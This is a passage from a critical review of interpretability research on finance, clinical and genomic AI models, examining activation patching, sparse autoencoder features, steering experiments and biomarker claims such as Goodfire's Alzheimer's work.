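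In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the probability of a "sell" recommendation by 3.2 percentage points. The effect shrank as the team added unrelated text, and became indistinguishable from noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. But at 128,000 tokens, the model could still state the facts for all 12 companies when asked directly. In tests on 20 real annual reports, the model also found the disclosure every time, but its judgement hardly depended on the disclosure when it was given the full report.

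Liu and Liu then examined how the model carries information forward. It uses a compressed running summary of the text and attention back to the original passage. They moved the summary from one run to another, which is activation patching on a larger scale. Inserting a summary made without the disclosure into a run on a document that contained it removed about two-thirds of the disclosure's influence, even though the model could still attend to the original passage. The reverse swap recreated nearly half of the influence.

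This explanation led to a testable prediction. If the information gets lost on the way to the decision, repeating the key facts in structured form just before the decision should help more than giving the model extra time to reason. Repeating the facts raised the influence at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 percentage points, and all 12 companies moved in the expected direction. Extended reasoning did not restore the influence. The study is an early draft, but it uses patching as one step in a larger argument and connects the result to something a bank could change in its own system.

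Liu and Liu found that a model can represent a fact without that fact affecting its judgement. This is another reason to doubt the 20 per cent trigger, because activity in finance features shows at most that the model has represented financial information.

### A dial for investment advice

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, use an internal intervention to control a model and make little attempt to explain it. Their model sees equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 shares and must say "buy" or "sell". The bias score is

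$$\pi = \frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{N_{\text{buy}} + N_{\text{sell}}}$$

so a model that says "buy" 65 times in 100 scores 0.3, and a neutral one scores 0. The team adds a constant to a single neuron and sees how the score changes. In all five open models that it tested, the score rose or fell steadily as the constant increased, and in four of them it covered nearly the whole range from always selling to always buying.

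The team used gradients to narrow the search to a small set of neurons and then measured each one's actual effect, as Kramár and colleagues recommend for such estimates. It set the strength of the adjustment on half of the shares and checked it on the other half. For the best neuron in Qwen3-8B, the typical error was 0.038 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores on seven standard tests of general and financial ability showed no systematic decline. Adjusting neurons kept working as the text got longer, while a written instruction lost its effect.

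Tatsat and Shater ran none of these checks on their credit-risk steering. Even with these checks, Park and colleagues don't establish what the neuron represents, and they define neutrality as equal numbers of "buy" and "sell" recommendations, which doesn't measure whether the advice is good. Adjusting the neuron also changes which evidence the model searches for and which it mentions in its reasons. A client who read a well-argued recommendation to buy would have no way of knowing that the adviser had adjusted the neuron.

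### Methods for markets

Some of the latest work applies SAEs to non-language models. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) studies a model that compares pictures of share prices. It trains an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's internal descriptions of the charts and names the features by looking at the charts that activate them. It identifies features related to returns by moving forward year by year, never using later outcomes to choose features for an earlier test year. The Barclays headline experiment lacked this precaution. The subtitle of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) also describes it as a leakage-controlled study, where leakage means accidentally using information that a trader would not have had at the time.

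*Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) moves further from the original purpose. It cites Bricken and colleagues but applies the SAE to cryptocurrency returns instead of a model's activations, and ranks the currencies for trading by how well the SAE reconstructs their returns. With no other network to explain, the SAE is another statistical tool for investors, and the natural test of it is whether the trades make money.

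### A production system outside banking

There seems to be no public record of a bank using activation patching or SAEs in a live system. The closest documented case is at Rakuten, one of Goodfire's early partners. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that use SAE features to detect personal information in the text that Rakuten's AI agents handle, and calls this one of the first uses of SAEs with a production model.

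Real customer messages are too sensitive to train on freely, so probes trained on artificial examples need to work on real messages. Goodfire reports that SAE probes did this much better than other probes, and that they performed about as well as a separate language model acting as a judge, at a much lower cost. Goodfire sells this technology and has reason to present it favourably, but it did test the probes on real data and against the alternatives a customer would consider. Its task is also easier to check than fair lending, because people can usually agree on whether a message contains a phone number.

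## Interpretability of clinical language and imaging models

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues at Northeastern University (2025) looked for where a language model represents a patient's gender and race, and tested whether changing that representation alters the model's medical judgement. Tripathy and Buckmann later did something similar with the race of mortgage applicants. Other groups use SAEs to describe what medical imaging models have learned from X-rays and scans.

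### Turning Sarah Johnson into John Smith

Ahsan and colleagues built on a finding by Zack and colleagues that GPT-4 exaggerates real differences between groups when it invents patients. When asked for people with rheumatoid arthritis, GPT-4 described women 97 per cent of the time, while the true share is about 66 per cent. Outsiders cannot patch GPT-4's internal activations, so the team used OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. For each disease, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 short case descriptions. Women made up 98 per cent of OLMo's sarcoidosis patients and 94 per cent of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 64 and 76 per cent in American studies.

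To find where the gender comes from, the team took activations from the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into the model while it read a vignette prompt. It patched the output of one feedforward layer at one token at a time, and scored each patch by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

where *p* is the probability of "Male" before the patch and *p*\* is the probability after it. A patch that raises the probability from 2 to 51 per cent covers half the remaining distance to certainty and scores 0.5. Averaged over six diseases, the score pointed to layer 18 at the last token of the disease's name, which for multiple sclerosis is the end of "sclerosis". The average hides some variation. For sarcoidosis and rheumatoid arthritis, an earlier piece of the name worked better, perhaps because the model recognises the disease before the name is complete.

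The team then generated 1,000 vignettes before and after patching this position. Copying the activation at its normal strength did not change the patients' gender. When the team multiplied it by two or more, every patient became male. In one example, Ms Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became Mr John Smith, aged 45, with the same disease and much the same medical history. The new text was about as predictable to a second language model as the old, so the patch had not garbled it.

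### What doubling the activation does to the causal claim

Ahsan and colleagues don't explain why the plain patch fails. A likely reason is that the other layers still indicate a woman, and the patched layer's contribution is too small to outweigh theirs unless doubled.

A plain patch tests the effect of making one part of the model act as it does for the word "Male". Doubling the patch makes that activity twice as strong, a level that, like the forty-fold push in the mortgage study, may never occur in normal use. The experiment therefore shows that patching layer 18 can control the patient's gender, but not that OLMo normally determines the gender there. The failure of the plain patch is some evidence that it doesn't, or at least not there alone. The team also doesn't report removing the layer's usual contribution to see whether the stereotype weakens.

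Still, a random change to the activation would be very unlikely to make every patient male, so the activation must carry information about gender. One patch also worked at normal strength. When the team copied an activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into a prompt about colon cancer, the share of women rose from 8 to 96 per cent. These two prompts differ only in the disease, so they make a better pair than "The patient is Male" and a vignette request. However, the patch may have carried over some information about pregnancy as well as gender.

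Outside medicine, the activations needed more amplification. The team tested an activation from the word "prostate" on sentences that Vig and colleagues had used, such as "The nurse was fired because". It used 20 sentences to choose an amplification factor of five, which then changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 others. The remaining sentence needed a factor of seven.

### Race, depression and diagnosis

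Race was harder to locate than gender. In OLMo's output, 74 per cent of hepatitis B patients were Asian and 69 per cent of sarcoidosis patients were Black, compared with about 21 and 38 per cent in American studies. Patches in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20 affected race, but no single layer controlled it as layer 18 controlled gender, even with scaling. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers together worked better. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three other open models, where information about race and ethnicity is also spread out and the emphasis on aspects such as geography or language varies by model.

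In a more clinical test, Ahsan and colleagues took hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. They assigned a gender or race by patching the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt, again at double strength, rather than at the position they had found with the vignettes. OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white patients.

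The team also tried writing the gender or race into the prompt, which gave gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. A hospital could therefore have learned the same thing about gender from prompts alone, but the race gap from patching is nearly twice as large as the one from prompting. Ahsan and colleagues argue that mentioning race openly in a prompt may mask a model's bias, which patching would then reveal. But a doubled activation could also exaggerate the bias, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Not every gap is an error, because doctors do diagnose depression more often in women.

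In the last test, OLMo produced ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The position of the correct diagnosis differed by an average of 0.24 places between men and women and 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant over 500 lists, but each comparison used a single patient case, so the results provide little evidence about other patients.

### A feature that mixes race and violence

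Two members of the team, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), followed up with SAEs in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They used Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope SAEs, with funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. They first had to discard many of the feature labels on Neuronpedia. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance was active on heart valve replacements, and one labelled as highways was active on dialysis and blood flow. Tatsat and Shater had relied on Neuronpedia labels to choose their finance features.

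Ahsan and Wallace trained a probe to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mention race. The most predictive feature was active on the phrase "African American", as expected, but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they increased this feature's activation, the share of patients classified as likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activation of features associated with white patients had little effect. None of the model's written explanations gave race as a reason.

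That last result supports the safety researchers' case for looking inside models. But Ahsan and Wallace slightly overstate how isolated the change is when they describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. The feature also activates on text about violence, so raising it may suggest violence directly.

They next tried to remove the bias, first in invented vignettes. The table gives the share of patients whom the model described as Black.

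| Condition | No intervention | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the prompt every time. The reverse was true when the model had to judge real hospital notes or decide who should get pain relief. Removing seven or nine race features changed its preference between "Yes" and "No" by at most 2.9 per cent and slightly narrowed the racial gap in two of five tests. Prompting the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

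### Bias or biology?

Neither study can show whether a model uses age, sex or race as a crude shortcut or because disease and demographics really overlap. Glaucoma, for example, becomes more common with age, and both aging and glaucoma change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If erasing age from a model's activations makes the model worse at detecting glaucoma, either explanation could be right.

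If erasing age and sex from a model's activations lowers its diagnostic accuracy, the model may have been using demographics as a shortcut, or the disease may share some of their directions. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) separates these explanations by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where numbers allow, the same sex. Demographics no longer predict the diagnosis within these pairs, so if erasing them still lowers accuracy, the disease must share some of their directions. Erasing any two directions lowers accuracy slightly, so Sharma also erases directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes and subtracts the resulting drop.

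Erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by as much as 0.09. After matching, the drop never exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that the models were using shortcuts. Tests with planted answers support the method, although it can miss a small overlap.

Further training made one shortcut worse. On a small set of eye photographs, it left the AUROC almost unchanged but raised the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed this change, which would have harmed older people with healthy eyes.

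### MedSAE and its 21 features

Sharma began with properties that already had names. SAE features have none, and imaging researchers have mostly left the naming to other AI models.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a model of chest X-rays and their reports. MedCLIP turns each image into 512 numbers, which the SAE rewrites using a set of 8,192 features. To see whether a feature tracks one medical finding or many, the team correlated it with every finding in a labelled collection, turned the correlations into shares *p* that add up to one, and computed the entropy:

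$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

A feature tied to a single finding has an entropy of 0. The average was 2.25 for the SAE's features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's original numbers. Raising 2 to these powers converts them to an equivalent number of findings, 4.8 for the typical SAE feature and 5.2 for the typical original number. The gain is small, and the team had picked this SAE because it had the lowest entropy on the same images.

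MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, then described each feature based on the X-rays that activated it most. As a test of each description, MedGemma had to use it to pick out the matching images from a set in which half activated the feature. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The team found 21 different descriptions that scored above 70 per cent, compared with two for MedCLIP's original numbers. The SAE has an advantage in this comparison because it has 16 times as many candidates. Comparing the full distributions of scores accounts for this and still favours the SAE, though the curves have similar shapes. A control with shuffled names did worse, so the names are not arbitrary. But four of the 21 descriptions refer to fluid around the right lung and two to a normal X-ray, so there are fewer than 21 separate concepts.

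### What "87.8 per cent" means

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues at Stanford used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They report that ten SAE features recover up to 87.8 per cent of the "downstream performance" of BiomedParse, a biomedical image model. The tasks concern anatomy, and the images include no cases of disease, so the figure doesn't measure diagnostic performance.

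It is also a share of an AUROC. BiomedParse's full set of 1,536 numbers scores 0.907, and 87.8 per cent of that is about 0.80. Because chance is 0.5, ten useless features would already "recover" 55 per cent. Counting only performance above chance gives

$$\frac{0.796 - 0.5}{0.907 - 0.5} = 0.73$$

The team's own control supports the same point. SAEs trained on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.65, roughly 70 per cent of the full score, even though that copy had learned nothing. The trained model clearly does better, and describing anatomy fairly well with ten features is useful, but 73 per cent is a fairer summary than 87.8 per cent.

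To name the features, the team chose the 100 from each model that were most specific to particular organs. They gave MedGemma five images for each feature, along with details such as the type of scan and the anatomy shown, and had it write a description. They then gave the same five images to a separate run of MedGemma, which had to pick the right description from five. It ranked the right one first for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of those from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

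This is an easier test than MedSAE's. The judge sees only images that activate the feature, the same ones used to write the description. It can confirm that "axial CT of the abdomen" fits five pictures of abdomens, but not that the feature stays inactive on other scans. The wrong options were descriptions of randomly chosen features, and many of them probably referred to another part of the body.

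Both teams give most attention to their best features, but Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) scored almost all of theirs in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. The Microsoft team studied MAIRA-2, which drafts radiology reports, and had GPT-4o name 16,299 of the sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features. Only 288 of the names, or 1.8 per cent, scored above 0.75 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, and about 7,500 scored below 0.5.

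The team also steered MAIRA-2 with well-named features, which caused more unintended changes to its reports than intended ones. Increasing a feature for "immediate notification of findings by telephone" made the model report a partly collapsed lung that was not in its original draft.

### Did clinicians check the names?

Most studies that named the features of clinical models did not have clinicians check the names. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Rad, an early and influential system in which a language model names the features of an X-ray model and then writes reports from the names. One radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports by SAE-Rad and two other systems, and found about half as many significant errors in SAE-Rad's. This is evidence that the reports are good, but it does not test the names, since a good report can come from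 a poorly named feature.

| Study | Who named the features | Who tested the names | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The team, by altering images for two features | One radiologist reviewed finished reports |
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text alone | A language model | No review reported |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma | MedGemma | No review reported |
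| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma | A separate run of MedGemma | No review reported |

When the same model writes the names and judges them, its mistakes can go undetected. If MedGemma confuses fluid in the lungs with infection, it may write the wrong name and then rate it as correct. Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts still need to validate the names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation "a key next step".

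Sharma asked an ophthalmologist who did not know the diagnoses to review 19 features from a model of eye photographs. The ophthalmologist judged 13 of them clinically meaningful. Four of the six rejected features tracked the image border or the quality of the picture. Two of the rejected features predicted short-sightedness and cataract well, so a feature can be predictive without having a sensible explanation. However, the cataract feature responded to haze, which a clouded lens might well cause, and another specialist might have accepted it.

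Sharma calls this a single-reader pilot, and experts do disagree. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, four pathologists labelled computer-generated pictures of what a tissue model had learned, and their labels varied more for cancers that look alike. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) expect experts to disagree about text features too. One doctor might label a feature for chest pain and abnormal heart tests "myocardial infarction" and another might label it "unstable angina". The researchers recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how often reviewers agree.

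### What clinical research would ask for

Clinical researchers would want to know whether an explanation holds for real patients at other hospitals, and whether it improves what doctors do. The imaging studies use real scans, and Wesp and colleagues reserved the scans from three of their ten institutions for testing. The language studies are weaker on this point because OLMo generated the vignettes, and the real notes in both Northeastern studies come from one Boston hospital. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) does better by repeating its whole analysis of six heart-recording models on an outside group of patients. Single SAE features again matched clinical concepts better than random ones did.

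Predicting patients' outcomes is a harder test for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a model of hospital records. When the researchers kept later information from leaking into the predictions, the model's ordinary activations did as well as the SAE features or better. On one set of intensive-care records, the AUROC was 0.914 for the ordinary activations and 0.836 for the features. Only 21 per cent of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, which raises the question of how stable any named feature is.

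No published trial seems to have measured how SAE explanations affect doctors' decisions. Evidence on other kinds of explanation is limited. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, covers 20 studies of AI for bedside scans. Fifteen don't mention explainability, two showed explanations to users, and none tested whether users understood the explanations or acted differently because of them.

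The most encouraging results come from explanations in terms that doctors already use, such as anatomical landmarks or diagnostic criteria. Another 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found six studies of such explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants across six hospitals, users judged the explanations useful in 75 per cent of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heatmaps of important pixels low for trust and usefulness, while seven radiologists in a different study did well with explanations based on concepts. SAE features might offer similar explanations if they were labelled correctly, but nobody chose them to match diagnostic criteria.

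A randomised experiment could test whether a list of active SAE features improves diagnostic accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments with help from GPT-4. The researchers compared the accuracy of radiologists who saw only a diagnosis, five ranked possibilities, or step-by-step reasoning. The same experiment could be run with and without the feature list. It would need to include cases that the model gets wrong, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could do harm.

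### From describing a model to trusting it

The first Northeastern study, by Ahsan and colleagues, aims at understanding. In their abstract, they ask whether they can "identify activations within LLMs that encode sociodemographic information", which their experiments address. They also write that gender "can be reliably manipulated at inference time via patching", but this statement leaves out the doubling.

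In their abstract, Renzulli and colleagues call their work "a scalable step toward clinically reliable representations". However, they measured agreement between an SAE and MedGemma, and reliability in a clinic would depend on patients and doctors, whom they did not study. Wesp and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they call SAEs "a promising pathway towards interpretable, concept-driven medical vision systems". In the paper's last sentence, they go further and describe predictions that can be "inspected, communicated, and trusted in clinical practice", although their experiments were on normal anatomy. Abdulaal and colleagues call their system "verifiably faithful" to the X-ray model, although it writes its reports from feature names that a language model supplied.

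The two teams that looked hardest for failure wrote the most cautious abstracts. Ahsan and Wallace tried their method on realistic tasks and write that "our results are mixed". Bouzid and colleagues counted unintended changes and report "mixed success". Both teams could have reported more positive results if they had stopped at the vignettes or the best-named features.

Review articles present interpretability to a wider medical audience as a way to build trust. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a 2026 review of cancer research, recommends checking models against known biology and studying how explanations affect treatment decisions, and calls such work "essential for regulatory acceptance and clinician trust". Metzger and colleagues, writing for doctors, suggest in their abstract that SAEs may be essential for deploying language models as "trustworthy cognitive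 aids in clinical medicine". Later they describe SAEs as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", and warn that a model's features cannot establish that its recommendation is correct or safe.

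## Looking for disease markers inside biological models

Most of the medical studies described so far look inside a model to check it for bias or shortcuts, or to describe what it has learned. Goodfire also looks inside models to learn something new about disease, which it calls "model-to-human knowledge transfer" in its February 2026 funding announcement. Its first example is a chess project in which Tom McGrath, one of its founders, helped extract new concepts from the game-playing AI AlphaZero and teach them to a grandmaster. A model trained on blood samples or DNA might likewise have learned signs of disease that no researcher has noticed.

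Someone who searches a model for disease markers to develop a blood test needs a marker that works in new patients. Even a misreading of the model could lead to one, and biologists can test it without using the model. Checking a model for hidden bias, by contrast, requires an explanation that is true of the model.

### How Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease in blood

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, known as cell-free DNA, into the blood. These pieces can carry chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control which genes are active and form different patterns in different types of cell. The length of a piece is also informative, because cells wind their DNA around protein spools that shield the wrapped part from the enzymes that cut up the rest. The most common length in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs, or letters of DNA. About 147 wrap around the spool and about 20 sit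 next to it, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026).

Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for one letter of DNA or one methyl group. Pleiades first learned to predict the next token, as a language model does. To detect Alzheimer's disease, the company added a classifier that combines a person's DNA fragments into a summary of each genome region, then combines those summaries into one for the whole person. The classifier uses only regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

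The data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. For a separate test, the researchers used data from 25 people in another cohort, OPTIMA. This group differed from the first mainly in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them, and in any effects of how their samples were collected and sequenced. It is unclear from Goodfire's account whether the 81 include these 25.

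### From nine features to eleven measures

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers from both companies worked out which signals the classifier relies on. They began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. From the activations, the probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but they were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. As always with probes, this did not show which of these signals the classifier used.

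They then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to dominate because earlier Alzheimer's research had emphasised it.

Gradients give only estimates, so the obvious follow-up is to remove the nine features and measure how much worse the diagnoses get. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for potential customers, mentions removing the primary signals to study the weaker ones behind them, but the research post gives no results from doing so.

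The team also examined how Pleiades represents fragment length. When reduced to three dimensions, the activations lie along a U-shaped curve, with short fragments at one end and long ones at the other. A sharp bend or a flat stretch might mark lengths that the model represents with unusual precision. But the post's results section reports minimum curvature near 167 base pairs, while its discussion reports peaks at 147 and 167. Because the two sections contradict each other about 167, the curve is weak evidence that the model treats this length specially.

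Next, the researchers tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments in a certain size range, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. For each measure, they then replaced a person's raw values with ranks, which showed how each region compared with that person's other regions. If a laboratory's procedure shortened all of a person's fragments equally, the ranks would stay the same.

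With so many candidates and so few people, some measures will separate patients from controls by luck. The team therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the measures that were selected at least 90 times. Eleven measures met this threshold, and a logistic regression combined them into a single score. Many of the eleven describe DNA fragments shorter than the length that winds around a protein spool.

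Resampling filters out measures that depend on a few unusual people. But every resample draws on the same group, so only the separate cohort of 25 people could show whether a measure depends on a quirk of that whole group.

### What 25 people can show

The researchers applied the same selection process to two older kinds of measure, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from. The cell types can point to a disease because one that kills certain cells should release more of their DNA.

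| Measures in the classifier | AUROC in the separate cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one control. The fragment-length classifier would give the patient the higher score in about 122 of them, and the methylation classifier in about 86. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so a change in one patient's score could move the AUROC by as much as 0.08.

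The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, which is reasonable evidence that the classifier does better than chance in this cohort, though it may do only slightly better. The interval for methylation includes both 0.5 and 0.78, so methylation may be useless here or as good as fragment length.

Comparing the two classifiers requires an interval for the difference between them, which Goodfire does not report, because one classifier can be better than the other even when their separate intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the published numbers gives the gap of 0.23 an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55 if the classifiers' errors were unrelated. Their errors are probably related because both scored the same people, which would narrow the interval. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the lower end to about zero, so the result is borderline at best. Fragment length is the more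 promising marker for a follow-up study, but the claim that it generalises better than methylation needs to be tested on more people.

The same goes for the combined classifiers. Goodfire describes the three kinds of measure as additive, but 25 people are far too few to distinguish 0.84 from 0.78.

The team also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire suggests this may mean the classifier is specific to Alzheimer's and doesn't detect neurodegeneration in general. That may be right, but a classifier that relied on some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's data.

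Such peculiarities are a known concern with this kind of test. *Nucleic acid liquid biopsies in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of blood markers, reports that the amount of cell-free DNA varies greatly between people, and that some of this variation may come from how laboratories collect and process samples. Goodfire lists the problem among the limitations of its own work. Fragment length may track the disease or some other difference between the patients and the controls.

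### How much came from cancer research

Oncologists were measuring fragment length well before anyone studied the internals of Pleiades. It is among the most thoroughly studied properties of cell-free DNA, and fragments from tumours tend to be shorter than other fragments. Goodfire cites cancer studies from 2019 and 2025, and says it chose its seven measures because of both this literature and its findings about the model.

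The SAE pointed to fragment length as the type of signal to examine. Cancer research supplied both a precedent for measuring short fragments and the hypothesis that they indicate disease. The size ranges came partly from the curve in Pleiades and partly from what biologists already knew about how cells package DNA.

Goodfire prefers to describe its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model helps researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first. The claim is modest and sensible, but the study has no comparison that would test it. Anyone who had read the cancer papers could have calculated the same 2,478 measures without an SAE. In a proper test, several teams would rank possible markers, with only half of the teams seeing the SAE results, and researchers would compare how many of each group's choices held up in new patients.

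Goodfire's claim of novelty is shakier. The company says earlier research had not tied Alzheimer's to fragment length, and that nobody had systematically applied this kind of measure to the disease. But *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison in which Alzheimer's patients and healthy people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA but notably different fragmentation patterns. The review suggests using the differences for diagnosis. Another 2025 review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, discusses fragmentation as a potential marker in diseases of ageing, including neurodegenerative ones. Researchers had also studied other disorders affecting the brain. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 people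 who had just had a stroke with 20 healthy people.

Goodfire may still have been the first to test so many length measures, region by region, in Alzheimer's, but this class of biomarker was not new.

### A proof of concept becomes a "major finding"

The research post, dated January 28, 2026, calls the work "an early proof-of-concept". It notes the small sample and wide intervals, and explains that interpretability shows which signals drive a model's predictions, not whether those signals reflect the disease's biology.

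The funding announcement came out eight days later, the same day as SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In it, Goodfire called the same result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). The customer page takes a middle position, announcing a novel class of biomarkers as an outcome but saying the results would lead to clinical uses only "if validated".

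Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, which advertises to life science companies, repeats the claim about a first major finding. It also describes the classifier as "validated on an independent cohort, outperforming prior biomarker classes", without giving the number of people or the intervals. People in machine learning often call a model validated once it has done well on data it was not trained on, and the description is fair in that sense. A doctor would expect a validated biomarker to have held up in larger groups of patients, and the customer page describes that validation as still in progress.

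The customer page says the details will appear in a forthcoming publication, and the research post mentions tests in larger cohorts. Neither the publication nor the test results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. A good study of a blood test can easily take longer than a year, so their absence isn't suspicious in itself, but the "first major finding" is still based on only 25 people.

GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades at 15 British sites in a clinical study called SANDBOX, to help sort patients with suspected neurodegenerative conditions. The study could show whether Pleiades is useful, but it wouldn't settle whether the eleven measures are, because the full model can also use methylation and everything else in the fragments. GEN also repeats the claim about a novel class of biomarkers, but credits Pleiades with demonstrating it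 and does not mention Goodfire.

### Predicting which genetic variants cause disease

Goodfire hoped for even broader discoveries when it announced its partnership with the Mayo Clinic, saying that genomic models might contain patterns "beyond current human understanding", such as new biomarkers. The main published result so far is more practical, a tool for judging whether a change in someone's DNA is likely to cause disease.

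Doctors need such a tool because genetic tests often turn up changes that nobody can interpret. A genetic counsellor who finds an unusual variant in a sick child looks it up in ClinVar, a public database of 4.2 million variants. About 2 million of these are "variants of uncertain significance", a result that can leave a family without a diagnosis for years.

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. Evo 2 was trained on the genomes of many species, but not on data about how people's genomes differ. The researchers run Evo 2 on the DNA sequence with and without each variant, subtract one set of activations from the other, and train the probe on the result to tell harmful variants from harmless ones.

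The activations form a long table *X*, with one row for each of *T* positions in the DNA, and the probe needs a summary of fixed size. The usual choice is to average the rows. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* explains what the average loses. Some proteins attach to a strand of RNA only if a particular sequence sits exactly on a loop in the strand. If one column of the table detects the sequence and another detects the loop, their averages will be the same whether the two coincide or lie far apart. The team instead uses

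$$C = \frac{1}{T} X^{\top} X$$

Each entry of *C* is the product of two columns' values, averaged over positions, so it is large when both columns are active at the same positions. The probe compresses the columns first because the full table of pairs would have millions of entries.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on about 839,000 single-letter variants in ClinVar (the abstract of the preprint, *EVEE*, gives 833,000). It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. Goodfire reports that it outperformed protein models such as AlphaMissense, earlier methods built on DNA models, and tools such as CADD, which combines more than 100 existing annotations. AlphaMissense covers only missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another, whereas the probe also covers variants in DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

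The explanations come from a second set of probes, each of which detects a feature biologists have already named, such as a splice site, where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA. The change in each probe's output between the normal and altered sequences gives a "disruption profile", which a language model turns into a written explanation. A language model also graded the explanations for 154 well-understood variants. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written only from basic facts about the variant.

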